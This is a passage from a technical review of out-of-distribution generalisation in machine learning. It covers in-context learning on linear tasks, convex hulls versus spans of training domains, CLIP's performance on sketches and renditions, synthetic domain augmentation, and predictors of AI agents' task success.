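The theorem doesn't show success beyond the convex hull. Its training tasks are drawn from a Gaussian, so they can lie arbitrarily far along each axis. For example, the task (0.6, 0.8, 0) is halfway between (1.2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.6, 0), which are both possible training tasks. Every point in the span is an average of this kind, so the hull of all possible training tasks is the same as their span, and the two differ only in the cap experiment.

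Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning appears to generalise out of distribution because the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. But models trained on a 15° cap fail on most of the sphere, although even a cap this narrow spans all ten dimensions. The table shows how wide a cap must be before each region contains every unit vector.

| Region built from the cap | Half-angle needed |
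|---|---|
| Convex hull | 180° |
| Cone (non-negative weights with any sum) | Just over 90° |
| Affine hull or span | Any angle above 0° |

The observed change at 120°, or 135° with noise, matches none of these. Tasks from any cap can be combined to produce every other task if negative weights are allowed, as in risk extrapolation, but a transformer won't necessarily learn to combine them this way. In these experiments, being in the span appears necessary for success on new tasks but isn't sufficient.

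One difference between the two studies is that Kwon and colleagues centre their tasks at zero. Their linear model's predictions are then proportional to the labels, so reversing the sign of every label in a prompt reverses the sign of the prediction, and the model has the same error on w and −w. It therefore couldn't do well near v and badly near −v, as the models trained on narrow caps did. Because the tasks in a cap are off-centre, a more flexible transformer can reduce its training error by learning that w tends to point towards v, which can cause errors on the other side of the sphere.

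In ten dimensions, the average task has length 0.76 in a 45° cap, 0.26 at 90° and 0.04 at 120°, so knowing which way tasks tend to point helps little at the threshold. This fits the ten-dimensional results, but in three dimensions the threshold is about the same even though the average task still has length 0.25 at 120°. Centring may explain why there is a threshold, but not where it is.

The covariance of the training tasks also matters, because their span doesn't show how much they vary in each direction. A direction in which they barely vary may be almost as unfamiliar as one in which they don't vary at all. By the formula for A, linear attention trained with 50 noise-free examples per prompt on a 15° cap would keep 96% of a task's component along v but only 23% of its components in other directions. After training on the whole sphere, it would keep 82% in every direction.

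With longer prompts, all these percentages approach 100%, provided the training tasks vary at least slightly in every direction. In Kwon and colleagues' analysis, the model fails outside the span because they let the variation there shrink to zero before they let the prompts grow. The linear theory therefore predicts that a model trained on a cap of any angle will succeed on the whole sphere once prompts are long enough, but this did not happen with GPT-2-style models and 50 examples. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) also discusses a bound that holds even for tasks far beyond those in training.

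A graded measure may predict error better than the span does. In *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) derive the exact error of linear attention for any mismatch between the covariances of the training and test tasks. They report that their measure of alignment also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers. But replacing w with −w leaves the covariance unchanged, so covariance alone can't explain failure on the opposite side of the sphere.

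Depth is a less likely explanation, since two layers gave the same threshold as ten. But even a two-layer GPT-2-style model has nonlinear parts that the linear model lacks. Training may also play a role, because Kwon and colleagues' theorem concerns the best possible weights, which training may not reach. Early in training on a 45° cap, Goddard and colleagues' model behaved as if it used only each input's component along v, and it learned to use the other components later.

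Neither group trained a model on a cap together with its mirror image. Adding the mirror image would centre the tasks at zero without changing how much they vary around zero in each direction. If a model trained on a 60° cap and its mirror image succeeded on the whole sphere, that would be good evidence that the earlier models failed because their training tasks were off-centre.

### Earlier tests with mixed functions and with language

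An older experiment found failures inside a convex hull, as reported in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023). The researchers trained a transformer on prompts that each came from either a straight line or a cosine wave, and it learned new functions of both types well. In a similar test with two kinds of linear function, a model trained on both did almost as well as models trained on only one.

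The model's predictions were erratic when a prompt came from a weighted average of a line and a wave in which both contributed substantially. They were reasonable when either one dominated. The model could handle any mixture of line prompts and wave prompts, but not every function in the convex hull of its training functions, because the hull also contains averages of lines and waves.

Kwon and colleagues' success with sums of cosines is consistent with this, because they used three fixed waves and the model had only three numbers to find. Yadlowsky and colleagues varied the frequency from prompt to prompt. The span of all such waves has infinitely many dimensions, and finding the right combination is much harder.

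The model's predictions also failed as frequencies became more extreme, although it handled fairly rare ones. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

In tests on language models, in-context learning has also worked mainly on familiar kinds of task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, examples in which a random linear rule assigned each word to one of ten labels. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when it could find the answer by looking up the same word earlier in the prompt.

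In another test, Llama had to give a word's antonym or translation with the letters reversed. It more often reversed the original word, which is a more common task. A GPT-2 model trained on the random word rules learned to apply them, which suggests that Llama failed because the rules were unfamiliar, not because they were too hard for a transformer. These results are from 2024 and don't show what current models can do. They also can't show whether the limit is the hull or the span, because nobody knows which tasks Llama's training text contained.

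## Whether enlarging the region helps

If models do best inside the region their training domains span, the obvious remedy is to enlarge that region. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this, which affect the hulls differently.

- **More samples per domain** can widen the sample hull. The mixture hull stays the same, because it depends on the domains' distributions and not on how many pictures someone has drawn from them.
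- **More real domains**, such as sketches added to photographs and paintings, enlarge the mixture hull unless the new domain is already inside it.
- **Synthetic domains** come from a program that alters the training pictures. They enlarge the mixture hull if the altered pictures are of a kind that no source contains.
- **Broad pre-training** uses millions of pictures from the web, which may include the target domain itself.

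In a fixed embedding, adding a domain can't shrink the hull or move it further from the target, because every weighted average of the old domains remains in the hull, with a weight of zero on the new one. So if accuracy on a target falls after someone adds a domain, that counts against the idea that a larger region is always better.

Researchers usually retrain the network after adding a domain, and the retrained encoder maps every image to a new point, so the hulls before and after can't be compared directly. They can be compared in a space that training doesn't change, such as pixel space or the output of a frozen encoder, but the hull there may have less to do with the network's decisions.

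Even in a fixed embedding, the 2019 risk bound doesn't imply that a larger hull is better. Suppose a new source reduces the target's distance from the hull from 0.40 to 0.30 but raises the largest distance between sources from 0.15 to 0.60. The sum of these two terms in the bound rises from 0.55 to 0.90.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a model that is optimal on every training domain also generalises if those domains are diverse enough to cover every combination of the factors that determine the label and the factors that merely accompany it. They add that nobody can verify this condition with only a few domains.

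### What web-scale training data contains

CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, did far better on sketches and paintings than earlier networks trained on ImageNet photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this improvement was due to sketches and paintings in CLIP's training data.

They started from about 200 million captioned web pictures, the LAION-400M collection with near-duplicates removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous. Classifiers trained on these labels then picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with a threshold strict enough for about 98% precision.

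The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of about 57 million pictures. They tested it on ImageNet and DomainNet test sets, after removing pictures that belonged to the wrong group.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
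| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The model trained only on natural images still did much better than guessing, which would rarely be right because the tests have hundreds of classes. But most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles came from having seen those styles in training, so broad pre-training helped here mainly by adding an otherwise unseen domain to the source domains.

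The same study shows that adding more samples of the same kind can do little to help. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models on between 4 million and 57 million natural images and compared each with a model trained on the same number of random web images. On most rendition tests, the models trained on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as the others, and this ratio hardly changed with the size of the training set. More data of the same kind had also often failed to help on large rotations and on materials with a missing element.

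The networks did learn something about renditions from natural images. When the researchers added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed web pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions. So CLIP didn't need near-copies of the test pictures, but it apparently needed other pictures in a similar style. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* similarly reports that how often objects appear in pre-training predicts how well CLIP handles combinations of them that never appeared together in training.

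### Adding other styles and other classes

Removing all renditions at once doesn't show whether sketches help with paintings, or whether sketches of dogs help with sketches of bananas. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested both questions in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They built smaller training sets by combining ImageNet-Captions, which is mostly captioned photographs, with DomainNet's photographs and its five other styles.

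In each experiment, one of the five was the test style. The researchers tested the models on 15 classes in that style, such as bananas, lions and saxophones, but the models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. There were four training set-ups:

- natural images only;
- natural images and the four other styles, with nothing in the test style;
- natural images and the test style, but without the 15 tested classes in that style;
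- natural images, the four other styles and the test style, again without the 15 tested classes in that style.

For comparison, they also trained models on pictures of the tested classes in the test style. They kept the training sets for each test style at a comparable size, so pictures in extra styles replaced other pictures. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Added to the natural images | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
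|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Other classes in the test style | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Both | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Both, and the tested classes in the test style | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Adding other styles helped a lot with sketches and clip art but not with paintings. Adding pictures in the test style itself often didn't help or even lowered accuracy, by about three points on both clip art and paintings when the only other data was natural images. The extra data can only have enlarged the mixture hull in pixel space, so these results count against the idea that a larger hull is always better. When the other styles were included, most of the differences from adding the test style were about as small as the variation between runs,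 including the fall from 30.1% to 28.1% on sketches.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were taking a shortcut. If every training sketch belongs to one of 330 classes, a model can learn to link sketches with only those classes, and it will then rarely answer "banana" for a sketch of a banana. The researchers replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy on the tested sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, and from 19.2% to 27.1% when training excluded the other styles. Neither version included a sketch of a tested class, so the models could learn the style equally well from both, and the gain came from removing sketches that favoured wrong answers.

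That was still below the 44.3% that the model reached after seeing sketches of the tested classes. For most styles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of training pictures of the tested classes in that style, and the gap closed only when all of them were included.

Once the training set included the tested classes, extra styles no longer helped. A model trained on natural images and sketches of every class scored 50.3% on the tested sketches, compared with 44.3% when the training set also included the four other styles. Extra styles also lowered scores on the other four test styles, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. A likely reason is that they took up space in a training set of limited size.

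Extra styles also helped less when the original data was broader. With CC12M, a larger web dataset that already contains many sketches and clip-art pictures, adding the other styles only raised accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 51.2%.

### Why some styles help and others don't

Kempf and colleagues also added the styles one at a time. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quick drawings made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Sketches helped most with clip art. How much a new domain helps therefore depends on the target.

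The clearest failure was on quick drawings, which are simple doodles. A model trained on quick drawings of some classes couldn't apply what it had learned to classes it had seen only in other styles. It recognised quick drawings of the first group 50.7% of the time, but of the second group only 1.7% of the time.

One possible cause was the captions. Half of the DomainNet captions named the style ("a doodle of a lion") and half did not ("an image of a lion"), which might have led the model to embed quick drawings separately from everything else. The researchers retrained it with captions that never named the style. The quick drawings were then much better aligned with the other styles in a plot of the embeddings, but accuracy on the unseen classes was even lower, at 0.7%.

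They then identified, for each class, the units in the layers before the final embedding that contributed most to the model's answer and the connections between them, and compared these networks across styles. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, quick drawings scored 0.218 and the other styles averaged 0.268. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model generalises to a new combination of class and style only if it processes the styles in sufficiently similar ways. If it processes quick drawings separately, it can't use what it learned about lions from photographs to recognise a drawing of one.

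Models that did generalise provide some support for this. Adding other styles increased the overlap between the main features of different styles' embeddings by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. However, these are correlations, and quick drawings look very different from other pictures, which could cause both the separate processing and the errors.

### Synthetic domains inside and outside the hull

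Collecting images in new styles is expensive, so many researchers generate them from the ones they already have. *Domain Expansion and Boundary Growth for Open-Set Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with one source domain, by removing backgrounds and varying the style.

In *Improving Generalization with Domain Convex Game*, Lv, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whether more synthetic domains are always better. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. The waves' amplitudes carry much of the style, while their phases carry most of the shapes. Lv and colleagues blended the amplitudes of two training pictures, kept the phases, and counted each resulting picture as a new domain.

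Accuracy on the cartoons and sketches of PACS did not rise steadily with the number of synthetic domains, and sometimes fell. These results appear only as curves, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the falls were. Having some synthetic domains was clearly better than having none. Average accuracy on PACS rose from 79.9% to 83.4%, with nearly all of the gain on art paintings and sketches.

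The remedy uses the idea of a convex game, which is unrelated to convex hulls. In such a game, a player adds at least as much to a larger team as to a smaller one. Here the players are training domains, and a team's score is how well the network does on a source domain held out from that training step. The method penalises the network when a domain adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one, and it discards the pictures that contribute most to the penalty.

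This raised the average to 86.3%. But a simpler version, which also used held-out source domains during training but didn't use the game, reached 85.7%. Most of the improvement over plain augmentation therefore seems to come from training with held-out domains.

Cao and Chen (2024), in *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, deliberately generate domains outside the hull. Ordinary mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pictures, which can never leave the sample hull. Cao and Chen instead summarise each domain by the mean and variance of its pixel values in each channel. They then treat a known domain D₁ as if it were already a blend of the other sources and some more extreme domain E₁:

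D₁ = λ₁E₁ + λ₂D₂ + … + λₙDₙ.

Solving for the extreme domain gives

E₁ = (1/λ₁)D₁ − (λ₂/λ₁)D₂ − … − (λₙ/λ₁)Dₙ.

The λ's are positive and sum to one, so the weights in the second equation also sum to one, but all except the first are negative. Risk extrapolation uses the same kind of step, but on the risks instead of the pictures' statistics. If paintings have a mean brightness of 0.4, photographs have 0.6 and λ₁ is 0.8, the extreme version of paintings has a mean brightness of 1.25 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35, which is darker than either source.

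A second round of mixing combines the extreme domains, with positive weights, into new ones, some inside the original hull and some outside. The method then rescales training images to match a new domain's mean and variance, and keeps their labels.

Cao and Chen added these domains to four training methods. The table gives average accuracy on PACS.

| Method | No synthetic domains | Only domains inside the hull | Domains inside and outside |
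|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.75% | 84.48% | 84.84% |
| DANN, which aligns the source domains | 83.57% | 84.33% | 85.06% |
| Mixup | 82.26% | 83.50% | 85.07% |
| SAGM, which modifies the optimiser | 84.20% | 84.45% | 85.08% |

Adding domains outside the hull improved all four averages by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. The largest gain on any single domain was 5.73 points, for DANN on sketches, and the inside domains alone gave 4.58 of those points. On DomainNet, the full method improved on each original method by less than a point.

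Cao and Chen define "inside" by a hull of summary statistics, which is closer to the centroid hull than to the mixture hull. Domains inside their hull can therefore still enlarge the mixture hull, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the mixture hull.

Their theory has a similar gap. The error bound tightens with more source domains, but it assumes that the domains are drawn independently from a wider population, and domains computed from the same three sources depend on those sources.

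### More agents, but not more benchmarks

Outside image recognition, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) found in *Divergent Paths* that the kind of diversity matters. They trained a small transformer to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task succeeds. A frozen text encoder embeds each of the agent's actions and each response from its environment, and the transformer turns the sequence into one vector. For a new task, the method averages the vectors of a few labelled successes and failures, then checks which average a new attempt is closer to.

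The attempts came from three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini) on three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. Gill and colleagues measured the predictor's performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

When they trained on one language model's attempts and tested on another's, the average AUROC was 0.795. It rose to 0.835 when they trained on two models' attempts and tested on the third's. They attribute the gain to the diversity of models alone, reasoning that all three attempted the same tasks. But a second model also adds more attempts, and sometimes more tasks, because they kept only tasks on which a model had both succeeded and failed at least eight times. For function calling, 36 training tasks qualified for GPT-5-mini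 and 93 for DeepSeek, so adding DeepSeek's attempts to GPT-5-mini's must have added at least 57 tasks.

Adding benchmarks did not produce useful predictions on an unseen one.

| Unseen benchmark | Trained on one other benchmark | Trained on both others | Untrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.763 or 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| Function calling | 0.745 or 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.807 |
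| Medical diagnosis | 0.617 or 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.678 |

Training on a second benchmark helped somewhat with customer service, but a transformer with random weights did better in every case. Training on other benchmarks apparently removed information that the text embeddings had contained.

The text encoder is frozen, so the hulls in its embedding space are comparable. Adding the customer-service data to the medical data can only have enlarged the mixture hull in that space, but AUROC on function calling fell from 0.777 to 0.763. The fall is small, and Gill and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs.

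### Region, nearness or shared features

When an extra domain helps, there are at least three possible reasons. The enlarged hull may contain the target or come closer to it, the new domain may be nearer the target than any of the existing sources, or the network may have learned features that work across domains. Most of these experiments change all three at once. Clip art, for instance, may help with sketches because it extends the hull towards them, because it resembles them, or because it teaches the network to rely on outlines.

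The same problem affects experiments where the region is known exactly. When Goddard and colleagues widened the cap of training tasks to about 120 degrees, transformers began to succeed on the whole sphere. But widening the cap also moves its edge closer to the tasks outside it, and may lead the network to learn a more general method.

A better experiment would vary the hull and the distance to the nearest source separately. Suppose two sources have centroids at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the target's is at (0, 1). The target is 1 unit from the hull and about 3.2 units from the nearest source. Adding a source at (0, 0) leaves the hull unchanged but puts a source 1 unit from the target. Adding one at (0, 10) instead brings the target inside the hull, but the new source is 9 units away, so the nearest is still about 3.2 units away. The source at (0, 10) should help more if the size of the region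 matters most, and the one at (0, 0) should help more if nearness does. The researcher would have to measure these positions in a space that doesn't change with training, and use images with only a few varying factors so that a target can fall inside the hull.

A test for shared features would keep the pictures the same and change only how the network processes them. Kempf and colleagues' experiment with captions, which used the same pictures in both versions, came closest. The quick drawings' embeddings moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on unseen classes did not improve. This suggests that being near the other domains in the final embedding isn't enough to improve generalisation to unseen classes.

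The experiment is still only partial evidence for shared features, because it covers one unusual style and Kempf and colleagues judged the alignment from a plot, without measuring any hull. They also didn't find a way to make the earlier layers process quick drawings like other pictures. If doing so had raised accuracy on the unseen classes with the same training pictures, neither a larger region of pictures nor a nearer source could have explained the gain.
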